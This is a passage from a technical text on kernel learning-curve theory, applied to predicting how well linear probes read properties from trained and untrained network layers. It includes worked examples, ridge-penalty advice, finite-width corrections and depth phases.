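The formula is easier to read in terms of the fractions

$$\ell_i = \frac{p\lambda_i}{p\lambda_i + \kappa}.$$

*Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) showed that, on average over training sets, a probe recovers the fraction $\ell_i$ of the property's component along mode $i$. This is the same kind of shrinkage as in the XOR example, with $p\lambda_i$ as the eigenvalue and $\kappa$ as an effective penalty that is never smaller than the real one. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) proved a version of this result for high-dimensional data,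 showing that kernel ridge regression on a finite sample behaves like regression on unlimited data with a larger penalty.

Rearranging the equation for $\kappa$ gives

$$\sum_i \ell_i = p\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\kappa}\right).$$

Without a penalty, and with more than $p$ modes, the recovered fractions add up to exactly $p$, the number of examples. The spectrum determines how this total is split among the modes. Modes with large eigenvalues have fractions close to 1, and the other modes make up the remainder. This tendency to recover more of the modes with large eigenvalues is called spectral bias.

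In terms of these fractions, the error on each mode is $E_i = (1-\ell_i)^2/(1-\gamma)$, with $\gamma = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i \ell_i^2$. The numerator is the squared fraction of the mode that the probe misses on average. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for the differences between training sets. Two modes can look alike on a small sample, so the probe attributes some of the property's variance to the wrong modes and makes errors there too. $E_i$ can therefore exceed 1, in which case a property lying entirely on that mode would get a negative $R^2$.

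If the labels contain random noise whose variance is $\sigma^2$ times the property's variance, the 2021 formula adds $\sigma^2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ to the error in predicting the true property. Scoring the probe against noisy test labels adds another $\sigma^2$.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan derived the noise-free formula in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020) by working out how the solution changes when the training set gains one example. The exact change is a ratio that is hard to average over random inputs, so they averaged its numerator and denominator separately, treated $p$ as a continuous variable, and solved the resulting differential equation. The formula is therefore an approximation. They reached the same result with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random samples. The formula describes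 an average over training sets, so a single probe fitted on a few dozen examples can score well above or below the predicted value.

### A worked example

Suppose a kernel has 10 strong modes with $\lambda = 0.05$ each and 490 weak modes that share a total of 0.5, or about 0.00102 each. The probe gets $p = 100$ examples and has no ridge penalty. Dividing the equation for $\kappa$ by $\kappa$ leaves

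$$1 = \frac{10 \times 0.05}{5 + \kappa} + \frac{0.5}{0.102 + \kappa},$$

and the solution is $\kappa \approx 0.448$. The probe recovers $5/5.448 = 0.918$ of each strong mode and $0.102/0.551 = 0.185$ of each weak one. Ten strong modes thus take up about 9 of the 100 available, and the 490 weak modes divide the other 91.

These fractions give $\gamma \approx 0.253$. The error is about 0.009 on a strong mode and 0.888 on a weak one. For a property with 60% of its variance on the strong modes, the total error is $0.6 \times 0.009 + 0.4 \times 0.888 \approx 0.36$, so the predicted $R^2$ is 0.64. For a property with 95% on the strong modes, the predicted $R^2$ is 0.95.

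Repeating the calculation for other numbers of examples gives:

| Examples $p$ | $\kappa$ | Error on a strong mode | Error on a weak mode | $R^2$, 60% on strong modes | $R^2$, 95% on strong modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.802 | 0.449 | 1.154 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.547 | 0.041 | 1.054 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.448 | 0.009 | 0.888 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 0.105 | 0.0001 | 0.209 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

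### Why scores at different sample sizes cannot be compared

The table covers one random layer and two properties, and its rows differ only in the number of labels. With more labels, the first property's $R^2$ rises from 0.27 to 0.92. If a researcher probed a trained network with 400 labels and an untrained copy with 100, the difference between their scores, 0.92 and 0.64, could look like an effect of training even if the two kernels were identical.

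A constant correction can't fix this, because the effect of more labels depends on the property. The gap between the two properties is 0.25 with 10 labeled examples, 0.36 with 50 and 0.07 with 400. By 50 examples the probe has nearly finished learning the strong modes, so more labels mostly help the property with more of its variance on the weak modes.

Even the order of two layers can change with the size of the training set. Canatar, Feather and colleagues plotted learning curves for several stages of a trained ResNet-18, with recorded brain activity as the target. For one brain area, a late stage had the lowest error of those plotted when the training set was small and the highest when it was large. With few examples, the error on modes with small eigenvalues hardly falls, so the differences between layers come mainly from modes with large eigenvalues. The ranking can depend on the modes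 with small eigenvalues when there are many examples.

The probes on the trained network and on the untrained copies should therefore get the same number of training examples, preferably the same ones. Comparing whole learning curves is better still, because training the network may have improved the score at 50 labels but not at 5,000. The formula also assumes independent examples. Ten thousand words from a hundred documents can carry less information about a property of the document than $p = 10{,}000$ independent examples would.

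### Setting the ridge penalty

In the worked example, $\kappa$ is 0.448 although the explicit penalty is zero. Nearly all of this comes from the weak modes, whose eigenvalues sum to 0.5. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan derived this effect for kernels that depend only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, with inputs spread evenly over directions in many dimensions. While the probe learns one group of modes, the eigenvalues of the weaker groups act as a penalty, and the property's variance on those groups acts as label noise. A probe with far more units than examples can therefore generalize well without an explicit penalty.

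An explicit penalty helps mainly when the labels are noisy. With $p = 100$ and clean labels, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the second property's $R^2$ from 0.95 to 0.92. If the labels contain noise with half the property's variance, the same change reduces the error in predicting the true property from 0.22 to 0.14. For a kernel whose nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the best penalty equals the noise variance at every sample size, in units where the eigenvalues sum to 1 and the property has variance 1.

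Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of the penalty in *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR*. In their experiments, it tended to increase the error for most targets but slightly reduced it for targets aligned with the eigenvectors of the smallest eigenvalues. They conclude that the penalty mainly provides numerical stability. The calculation with clean labels supports this conclusion, but the one with noisy labels shows why a researcher should still tune the penalty when people or another model mislabelled some of the data.

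The predicted score has to follow the same procedure as the probe. If the researcher tunes the probe's penalty by cross-validation, the matching prediction is the lowest value of $E$ over the same range of penalties. Three matters of scale can spoil the comparison:

- Only the penalty's size relative to the eigenvalues matters, and training often changes the overall size of the activations. A fixed penalty can then be strong for the untrained copy and negligible for the trained network, so it is safer to tune it separately for each.
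- The $\lambda_i$ are eigenvalues of the Gram matrix divided by $P$. The supplement to the 2023 paper includes this division, but the equation in its main text leaves it out. Without a penalty the omission is harmless. With one, it has the same effect as dividing the penalty by $P$.
- Some software minimizes the average squared error instead of the sum. Its penalty has to be multiplied by $p$ before it goes into the formula.

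### How well the formula fits real networks

The largest test on real networks comes from neuroscience. Canatar, Feather and colleagues took activations from 516 stages of 32 trained vision models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and used ridge regression to predict recorded neural responses in four areas of the visual cortex. The responses were to 135 texture images for the early areas V1 and V2, and to 3,200 images of objects for the later areas V4 and IT. They trained on 60% of the images with a penalty of $10^{-14}$, practically zero, and averaged the errors over five random training sets.

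Predicted and measured errors agreed with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.9 for V1 and V2. The eigenvalues and alignment for each stage were computed from that stage's own Gram matrix, so the agreement tests the formula, not the conjugate kernel. The formula accounted for nearly all the differences between stages, even though the activations came from real architectures and real images, which satisfy none of the idealized assumptions exactly.

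They measured the error over all $P$ images, including those in the training set, because the formula treats these images as the whole population. With almost no penalty and far more units than images, the regression fits the training images almost exactly, so nearly all the error comes from the other 40%. An error of 0.2 over all the images therefore corresponds to about 0.5 on the held-out ones, and the $R^2$ falls from 0.8 to about 0.5.

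The correction gives the right answer in an extreme case. If the activations for different inputs are all orthogonal and equally long, the training labels carry no information about any other input, so the held-out error should be 1. The formula gives $E = 1 - p/P$, and multiplying by $P/(P-p)$ gives 1. This factor is needed to predict the held-out score of a probe trained without a penalty. With a larger penalty, the error on the training inputs is no longer zero, so the factor is not exact. The simplest remedy is to estimate the modes from a pool many times larger than the training set.

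A large pool also makes the eigenvalues more accurate. Predicted and measured errors agreed steadily less as the share of images used for training increased. Canatar, Feather and colleagues attribute this to the smallest eigenvalues, which a finite sample tends to underestimate and which matter most when $p$ is large.

Experiments with calculated kernels also support the formula. Bordelon and colleagues used 8,000 MNIST digits and the NTK of a three-layer network, and the predicted curve matched both kernel regression and a trained wide network. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan used the NTK of a two-layer network to compare telling 0s from 1s with telling 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for both pairs, but the error fell much faster for 0s and 1s because more of the variance in their labels lay on the strongest modes.

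The formula is less reliable for inputs that vary in only a few dimensions. *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2022) notes that such predictions work very well on image benchmarks even though the data never satisfy their assumptions. It then analyses a classification task in which inputs become rare near the boundary between the classes. With a Laplace kernel, which has a sharp peak where the two inputs coincide, the prediction holds only if the penalty is well above a certain threshold. Without a penalty, the predicted rate at which the error falls is right only in the limit of many dimensions. A probe could run into this problem on synthetic inputs that differ only in an object's position and size, for example. For such inputs, it is worth checking the formula by running kernel regressions on a few random training sets.

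### Estimating the alignment from a finite sample

The alignment has to be estimated from labelled inputs, and the estimate is noisy. Random labels put an expected share of about $1/P$ of their variance on every eigenvector, so a share of that size on a weak mode is not evidence that the mode matters. With $P = 2{,}000$, a thousand such shares add up to half the variance. If the labels are noisy, some of the variance on the weak modes is noise that no probe could predict from any layer.

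The eigenvectors are also estimates. Liu and colleagues' error bound grows as the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues shrinks, because a small change in the sample can then mix the corresponding eigenvectors. This mixing affects the interpretation of single modes more than the predicted score. Modes with nearly equal eigenvalues have nearly equal $E_i$, so the prediction depends only on their combined share of the variance. Reporting the alignment for groups of modes is safer than reporting it for individual ones.

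For fully connected networks, we can avoid computing eigenvectors. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the eigenfunctions are approximately Hermite polynomials, a standard family of orthogonal polynomials, in the principal components of the inputs. The eigenvalue of a polynomial is the product of the variances of the components that appear in it, times a coefficient that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree. A property that is linear in a component with variance $s_1$ has eigenvalue $c_1 s_1$, and the product of two different components has eigenvalue $c_2 s_1 s_2$. The properties that are easy to probe in an untrained network are therefore simple functions of the directions in which the inputs vary most.

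With this approximation, Karkada and colleagues predicted learning curves on three image datasets, including ImageNet, without building a kernel matrix. The approximation is worse for simpler datasets, such as MNIST and tabular data, whose distributions are less Gaussian. They also found that estimating the alignment by taking the inner product of the labels with each polynomial assigns too much variance to some modes, because the polynomials overlap slightly on real data and the same variance is counted more than once. They correct this by going through the polynomials in order of degree and subtracting from each one whatever it shares with the earlier ones.

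If only the score matters and not the reasons for it, the alignment is unnecessary. *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator* (2020) estimates the squared error from the training data alone. With $K_p$ as the Gram matrix of the $p$ training inputs, the estimate is

$$\frac{p\; y^\top (K_p + \alpha I)^{-2}\, y}{\big(\mathrm{tr}\,(K_p + \alpha I)^{-1}\big)^2}.$$

Dividing it by the variance of the labels gives an estimate of $E$ that includes label noise. The estimator was very accurate for a variety of kernels on MNIST and on Higgs, a particle physics dataset. It divides the training error by a measure of how closely the kernel would fit arbitrary labels, and this ratio remains informative when both numbers are close to zero. Liu and colleagues object that training error predicts generalization poorly because a full-rank kernel matrix can fit any labels. Their objection applies to the raw training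 error but not to this ratio.

### Cumulative power and kernel-target alignment

Two simpler summaries are common. Cumulative power is the share of the property's variance on the first $\rho$ modes:

$$C(\rho) = \sum_{i \le \rho} W_i .$$

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan showed that, under the same kernel and without label noise, if one property has higher cumulative power than another at every $\rho$, it also has lower normalized error at every sample size $p$. If their cumulative power curves cross, which property has the lower error can depend on $p$.

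Cumulative power also gives a quick estimate of the score when the spectrum has a large gap. Canatar and Pehlevan, in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, approximate the error by $1 - C(\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the number of modes that the probe has enough examples to learn. The theorem of Mei and colleagues requires the number of examples to be much larger than the sum of the remaining eigenvalues divided by $\lambda_\rho$, and much smaller than that sum divided by $\lambda_{\rho+1}$. In the worked example, with $\rho = 10$, these limits are $0.5/0.05 = 10$ and $0.5/0.00102 = 490$, and $p = 100$ lies between them. The approximation gives an $R^2$ of 0.60 and 0.95 for the two properties, compared with 0.64 and 0.95 from the full formula.

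Kernel-target alignment condenses the comparison into one number, the cosine between the Gram matrix and the matrix $yy^\top$ of products of labels:

$$A = \frac{y^\top K y}{\|K\|_F\, \|y\|^2} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i W_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Canatar and Pehlevan use the version with centred kernels, which is known as CKA. It reaches 1 only if the kernel has a single nonzero eigenvalue and the property lies entirely on that mode.

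This number is quick to compute but a poor substitute for a predicted score. In the worked example, it is 0.19 for the first property and 0.30 for the second, whether the probe gets 10 examples or 400. It weights each mode by its eigenvalue, so weak modes contribute almost nothing even when there are enough labels to learn them.

Canatar and Pehlevan also found that high alignment does not guarantee high accuracy. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and compared each layer's alignment with test accuracy. Of the 36 networks that fitted the training data, one had an alignment of nearly 1 on the training images in its last two layers but a test accuracy of only 75.2%, compared with 94.7% for the best network. Across networks, test accuracy correlated at 0.85 with alignment on test images but only 0.53 with alignment on training images. Researchers should therefore compute a trained network's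 alignment on held-out inputs.

### From squared error to classification accuracy

For a property with two classes, the researcher can label them $+1$ and $-1$, fit a ridge probe and take the sign of its output as the predicted class. With more classes, the probe has one output per class, and the formula applies to each output separately. Bordelon and colleagues add up the outputs' errors, but the total is still a squared error, which does not determine accuracy.

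A probe can have a higher $R^2$ than another probe but lower accuracy. Suppose two classes are equally common and labeled $\pm 1$. A probe that outputs 0.1 times the correct label for every input has a mean squared error of $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and an $R^2$ of 0.19, but its accuracy is 100%. A probe that outputs the correct label for 90% of the inputs and the opposite label for the rest has a mean squared error of $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$ and an $R^2$ of 0.6, but its accuracy is 90%.

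Ridge regression always shrinks predictions towards zero to some degree, which lowers $R^2$ but doesn't affect accuracy as long as each prediction keeps its sign. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem about this difference in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*. As *Generalization for multiclass classification with overparameterized linear models* (2022) recounts, they found a regime in which the error rate of binary classification goes to zero while the regression error does not. Classification succeeds there with a much weaker preference for the relevant modes than regression needs.

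An output with the wrong sign is at least 1 away from its label, so the error rate cannot exceed $E$, and for balanced classes the expected accuracy is at least the predicted $R^2$. The real accuracy is usually much higher. A rough estimate treats the outputs within each class as Gaussian with mean $\pm m$, where $m = \sum_i W_i \ell_i$, and variance $s^2 = E - (1-m)^2$. The estimated accuracy is then the probability that a standard normal variable is below $m/s$.

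With 100 examples, the property with 60% of its variance on strong modes has $m = 0.62$ and $s = 0.47$, which gives an accuracy of about 91% at an $R^2$ of 0.64. The other property reaches about 90% with 10 examples, at an $R^2$ of 0.52. Two scores can therefore differ clearly in $R^2$ but be almost equal in accuracy. The Gaussian assumption is crude, because real errors tend to cluster near the class boundary.

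To predict accuracy, it is more reliable to run the kernel regression itself, as Park and colleagues did, and average its held-out accuracy over several draws of the $p$ training inputs than to use the formula. The formula can then explain the result in terms of modes. If the classes are unbalanced, the accuracy needs to be compared with the share of the largest class, since a probe that always predicts a class covering 90% of the inputs is 90% accurate but has an $R^2$ of zero or less.

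## Width: how far a real layer departs from the infinite-width kernel

The conjugate kernel describes a layer with infinitely many units, but real layers often have fewer units than the probe has labelled examples. How well the kernel predicts the probe score depends more on the ratio of the probed layer's width $N$ to the number of labelled examples $p$ than on $N$ itself.

### The Gram matrix of a finite layer

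The Gram matrix $HH^\top$ is the product of a $p \times N$ matrix and its transpose, so its rank is at most $N$. With more examples than units, at least $p - N$ of its eigenvalues are zero, even if the infinite-width kernel's matrix has full rank. The probe's output is a weighted sum of $N$ fixed functions of the input, so more labels improve the estimates of the weights but can't add functions.

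The entries of the matrix also fluctuate around the kernel, with a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. In the four-input ReLU example with a layer of 768 units, the standard deviation would be 0.034 for the entries that average 0.318 and 0.081 for the diagonal entries, which average 1.

These small errors add up in a large matrix. Suppose the inputs are all orthogonal under the kernel and have length 1, so that every eigenvalue of the kernel's matrix is 1. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, for large $p$ and $N$, the nonzero eigenvalues of the finite layer's matrix spread between $(1-\sqrt{p/N})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{p/N})^2$. With 768 units, they range from 0.55 to 1.58 for 50 examples and from 0.04 to 3.26 for 500. The layer is therefore close to its kernel on a small probing dataset but moves far from it as the dataset grows.

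### An extra ridge penalty and extra noise

Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, worked out how these errors affect a ridge probe. For fixed training inputs, the expected error over random draws of the $N$ features is the error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions across draws.

The average prediction is close to that of kernel ridge regression with a larger penalty $\tilde\alpha$, which solves

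$$\tilde\alpha = \alpha + \frac{\tilde\alpha}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{d_j}{d_j + \tilde\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the actual penalty, for activations divided by $\sqrt{N}$, and the $d_j$ are the eigenvalues of the kernel's $p \times p$ matrix. If there are more units than examples, $\tilde\alpha$ is at most $\alpha N/(N-p)$, or 2.9 times the actual penalty for 768 units and 500 examples. If $\alpha$ is zero, $\tilde\alpha$ is then zero too, and the average prediction is exactly the kernel's. If there are fewer units than examples, $\tilde\alpha$ stays above zero even when $\alpha$ is zero, because $N$ functions can't fit $p$ arbitrary labels.

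The variance acts like added noise because each untrained copy has different errors. In tests on 100 MNIST images of 7s and 9s, the error of the average prediction almost exactly matched that of kernel regression at the larger penalty. The proof requires Gaussian features, which ReLU activations are not.

*Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression* (Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette, 2023) proves a similar result for actual random layers, again with a larger ridge and a separate variance term. The proof assumes that the activations have mean zero, the nonlinearity has a bounded slope, and the width, input dimension and numbers of training and test examples grow in proportion. The resulting formula closely matched the measured test error on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 1,500 training images.

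### The learning-curve formula at finite width

Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, proved a formula that needs only the kernel's eigenvalues and the property's alignment with its modes. It extends the learning-curve formula to finite width. With $\ell_i = p\lambda_i/(p\lambda_i + \kappa)$ as before, $S = \sum_i \ell_i$ and $q = \sum_i \ell_i^2$, their equations reduce to

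$$\alpha = \kappa\left(1 - \frac{S}{p}\right)\left(1 - \frac{S}{N}\right), \qquad E_i = \frac{(1-\ell_i)^2 + r\,\ell_i(1-\ell_i)}{1-\Upsilon},$$

$$r = \frac{S - q}{N - q}, \qquad \Upsilon = \frac{S^2 + Nq - 2Sq}{p\,(N-q)}.$$

As $N$ grows, $r$ goes to zero and $\Upsilon$ goes to $\gamma$, so the formula reduces to the one for the kernel. The factor $1 - S/N$ produces the extra ridge. Label noise adds $\sigma^2\,\Upsilon/(1-\Upsilon)$ to the error.

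Without a penalty, $S$ equals the smaller of $p$ and $N$, so the number of units limits how much of the property a probe can recover in the same way the number of examples does.

The relative error of the formula is typically of order $1/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{p}$. The proof requires a positive penalty, which can be tiny, and a concentration condition on the eigenfunctions that many nonlinear layers violate. Defilippis and colleagues expect the formula to hold more broadly and confirmed its predictions on real datasets.

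### The error peak when examples and units are equal in number

Without a penalty, the probe's error is largest when the number of examples is close to the width. With fewer examples than units, many sets of weights fit the training labels, and the probe uses the one with the smallest norm. With many more examples than units, no set of weights fits every label, and the probe averages out the errors. When there are as many examples as units, typically only one set of weights fits the labels, including the part of them that the layer cannot represent.

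The spread of eigenvalues explains why this set of weights is so bad. At $p = N$, the lower end of the Marchenko–Pastur range is zero. An unpenalized probe divides by the eigenvalues, so it greatly magnifies whatever part of the labels lies along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. This happens even with clean labels, because variance on weak modes acts as label noise.

A ridge penalty stops the division by numbers close to zero and largely removes the peak. Averaging the predictions of many untrained copies also suppresses it, as Jacot and colleagues found, because most of the error at the peak is variance between copies. The peak was narrower in their experiments with 1,000 training images than with 100.

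### A layer of 768 units

In this example, the kernel has 10 strong modes with eigenvalue 0.05 each, as in the earlier worked example, but now 20,000 weak modes share the remaining 0.5. The property has 60% of its variance on the strong modes, and the labels are clean. The table gives the $R^2$ that the formula above predicts.

| Examples | Infinite width, no penalty | 768 units, no penalty | 768 units, best penalty |
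|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0.58 |
| 768 | 0.61 | no finite value | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

With 500 examples, the layer has more units than examples, so the probe fits the training labels exactly. Its average prediction over many copies of the layer would match the kernel's and score 0.60. A single copy scores −0.15, worse than always predicting the mean, and the whole difference is due to variance between copies. Tuning the penalty recovers nearly all of the lost score. The best penalty, about 2.3, lowers $S$ from 500 to 87, so the probe no longer fits most of the weak modes.

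With 768 examples, the probe is at the error peak, where the formula gives an infinite error. A real probe would score very poorly, and its score would vary a lot from copy to copy. A penalty of $\alpha = 0.001$ is too small to fix this, and still gives an $R^2$ of about −3.5. The best penalty, about 3.4, gives an $R^2$ of 0.58.

With 10,000 examples, the layer has far fewer units than examples, and its width limits the score. Without a penalty, the average prediction equals the kernel's with a ridge of 5.9. This ridge lowers the $R^2$ from 0.80 to 0.63, and variance between copies lowers it to 0.58. Tuning the penalty recovers only 0.02 because no penalty can add the functions that the layer lacks.

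The peak is also broad. With 2,000 examples, more than twice the width, the unpenalized probe reaches only 0.36. The two-level spectrum exaggerates how abruptly the width cuts off a property, because the eigenvalues of real kernels usually decline gradually.

### How many units are enough

Mei and colleagues proved that a random layer with $N$ units does as well as its kernel once $N \ge n^{1+\delta}$ for some fixed $\delta > 0$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Below $n^{1-\delta}$ units, the error is larger than the kernel's and depends on the width. In both cases, the smaller of $N$ and $n$ determines how many of the top modes the probe can learn, and increasing the larger hardly helps. When $N$ is a fixed multiple of $n$, the error can stay above the kernel's, but the gap shrinks as the multiple grows. In the example, a probe fitted without a penalty on 10,000 examples and 100,000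 units has an $R^2$ of 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the kernel.

The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The leading eigenfunctions are spread over many inputs and not concentrated on a few.
- After removal of the leading modes, the kernel assigns nearly the same squared length to every input, and a similar condition holds for the random weights.
- The spectrum has a gap at the point where the number of units or examples cuts it off.

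For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the modes are polynomials, and learning those of degree $k$ takes many more than $d^k$ units and many more than $d^k$ examples. Mei and colleagues tested this with $d = 50$ and a property with 40% of its variance on linear terms, 40% on quadratic terms and 10% each on cubic and quartic terms. The error was symmetric in the numbers of units and examples, with a large peak where they were equal. At this $d$, a layer of 768 units has many more than $d$ units but fewer than $d^2 = 2{,}500$, so a probe should recover the linear part well and much less of the quadratic part, however many labels it gets.

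An earlier result seems to contradict this. Rudi and Rosasco (2016) showed in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* that about $\sqrt{n}\log n$ random features are enough for an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 examples that is about 920 features, up to a constant, so 768 units would nearly be enough.

Rudi and Rosasco bound the worst error over all functions up to a given norm in the kernel's space, and the bound grows with the square of that norm. The property in the example has a squared norm of about 16,000 times its variance, because 40% of it lies on modes with tiny eigenvalues. Leaving out constants, the bound on its error is 160 times its variance, which is too loose to predict an $R^2$. Mei and colleagues characterize the error for a given property, so their result is the better guide for a probe. A layer with fewer units than examples can still match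 its kernel, but only if the property lies almost entirely on a few strong modes.

### Several random layers

In a deep network, the units of the probed layer are independent only conditional on the weights of the layers below. The finite widths of those layers therefore add further error relative to the infinite-width kernel.

Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, calculate how the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix change from layer to layer. They assume a fixed number of fully connected layers with Gaussian weights, and widths that grow in proportion to the number of inputs. The inputs must be nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length. The nonlinearity must be twice differentiable with bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU, and its output for a standard normal input must have mean 0 and variance 1.

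Under these assumptions, each layer changes the eigenvalues in two steps. The first replaces an eigenvalue $\mu$ with $(1-b^2) + b^2\mu$, where $b$ is the average slope of the nonlinearity. This moves the eigenvalues towards 1 and also happens at infinite width. The second step spreads them out again by the Marchenko–Pastur rule, and the effect is stronger in narrower layers. In a linear network $b = 1$, so infinitely wide layers would leave the input's Gram matrix unchanged, but every finite-width layer still distorts it.

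The predicted spectrum closely matched that of a random network with five layers of 10,000 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Fan and Wang first removed the images' ten leading principal components, because these produce large inner products between images. The prediction for the conjugate kernel also held without this step.

In *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis from the spectrum to the readout's error. They assumed Gaussian inputs and weights, nonlinearities with mean zero and bounded slope, and numbers of examples, input dimensions and units that all grow in proportion. For ridge regression, they proved an exact formula for the error when the property is a random linear function of the probed layer's activations, plus noise. For other properties generated by random networks, and for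 other convex losses such as logistic regression, the formula is a conjecture, though it agreed with simulations in 1,000 dimensions.

According to the conjecture, each random layer acts like a linear layer with added noise:

$$\varphi_\ell(x) \approx \kappa_1^\ell\, \frac{W_\ell\, x}{\sqrt{N_{\ell-1}}} + \kappa_*^\ell\, \xi_\ell ,$$

where $\xi_\ell$ is Gaussian noise and the two coefficients depend on the nonlinearity. In this regime a linear probe gains no access to nonlinear properties, unlike in the XOR example, where two input dimensions left few functions to learn. This agrees with the result on the sphere, where quadratic properties need many more than $d^2$ examples and units.

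The noise also produces a second error peak, so the error peaks both when the number of examples equals the input dimension and when it equals the width. More noise lowers the peak at the input dimension and raises the one at the width. In experiments by Schröder and colleagues, the noise decreased with depth in tanh networks, so deeper networks had a higher peak at the input dimension and a lower one at the width. The opposite happened with a linear function clipped at both ends. A researcher who sees an unpenalized probe do unexpectedly badly should therefore compare the number of examples with both the input dimension and the width.

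Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette's formula also applies to the last of several random layers in a real network, if the kernel is computed from the actual activations of the layer below. The result still depends on the random weights drawn for the lower layers, so it describes only one untrained copy of the network at a time.

### Comparing layers of different widths

With a well-tuned penalty, widening an untrained layer raises its probe score towards the kernel's prediction. For 500 examples, the predicted $R^2$ is 0.51 with 100 units, 0.58 with 768 and 0.60 with infinitely many. Without a penalty, the order can reverse, with 100 units scoring 0.43 and 768 units scoring −0.15, because the 100-unit layer is further from its peak error. Comparing widths therefore requires tuning the penalty separately for each one.

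A wide trained network may seem to have gained less from training than a narrow one because its untrained score was higher. Using the infinite-width kernel's prediction as the baseline can also hide a gain from training. Suppose a trained layer of 768 units scores 0.70 with 10,000 examples. This is below the kernel's 0.80 but well above the 0.60 of its untrained copies, so training did make the property easier to read. To show this gain, the prediction has to use the layer's actual width.

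The penalty also affects how large the gain from training looks. If a trained layer scores 0.62 with 500 examples, it beats the untrained copies by 0.04 when their penalty is tuned and by 0.77 when they have no penalty.

Wider layers also vary less from seed to seed, which makes a small effect of training easier to detect. But close agreement between seeds is not evidence that a layer is near its infinite-width limit. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette prove that when width and sample size grow in proportion, the test error converges to a single value that still includes the variance between copies of the layer with different seeds. These copies make different predictions but have about the same test error, so their scores can agree closely and all be well below the kernel's.

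### Checking whether the infinite-width formula is usable

A quick first check is to compute $S$ from the kernel's eigenvalues and the penalty, and divide it by the width. The extra ridge multiplies the penalty by $1/(1-S/N)$, so a ratio of 0.05 raises it by only about 5%. If the ratio is close to 1, the infinite-width formula will fail. A small ratio is encouraging but doesn't rule out variance between copies, so the prediction needs a test on untrained networks:

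1. Initialize untrained copies at the actual width and at two, four and eight times that width, widening all the hidden layers together. Keep the inputs, the labels and the division into training and test sets the same.
2. Fit the probe to several copies at each width. Either tune the penalty for each width or keep it fixed for activations divided by $\sqrt{N}$.
3. Average the scores of the copies at each width, and record how much they vary.
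4. Plot the average score against $1/N$. Once the layers are much wider than the number of examples, the points should lie close to a straight line, and its value at $1/N = 0$ estimates the score at infinite width.

In the example with 500 examples and no penalty, the predicted $R^2$ is 0.468 at 2,000 units, 0.545 at 4,000 and 0.575 at 8,000. Plotted against 1/width, a straight line through the last two points gives $2 \times 0.575 - 0.545 = 0.605$ at infinite width, close to the kernel's 0.602. A line through the first two gives 0.62, so it is worth adding wider layers until the estimate stops changing.

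If the extrapolated score differs from the kernel's prediction by more than the sampling error, width does not explain the difference, and the researcher should check the kernel and the penalty for the common errors described earlier. If the two match but the score at the actual width is clearly lower, the kernel is correct but the layer is too narrow for the infinite-width formula, and the researcher should use the finite-width formula or the scores of the untrained copies.

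## Depth: what survives a stack of random layers

In a wide untrained network, the lengths of the activations settle after a few layers. From then on, each layer applies the same map to the cosine between every pair of inputs. What a probe can read from a deep layer depends on where this map sends the cosines after many repetitions.

### The ordered, critical and chaotic phases

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out this map for random fully connected networks. The mean squared pre-activation of an input approaches a fixed value $q^*$, often within 4 layers. Identical inputs stay identical, so a cosine of 1 is always a fixed point of the map. Whether similar inputs move towards it depends on the slope of the map at that point,

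$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Call 1 minus the cosine the gap between two inputs. When the gap is small, each layer multiplies it by about $\chi_1$.

- **Ordered phase** ($\chi_1 < 1$): all inputs converge to the same activations. This happens when the biases are large relative to the weights, because every input receives the same biases.
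- **Chaotic phase** ($\chi_1 > 1$): similar inputs move apart, and the cosine between any two distinct inputs approaches the same value $c^*$ below 1. This happens when the weights are large.
- **Critical line** ($\chi_1 = 1$): the gap still goes to zero, but much more slowly than in the ordered phase.

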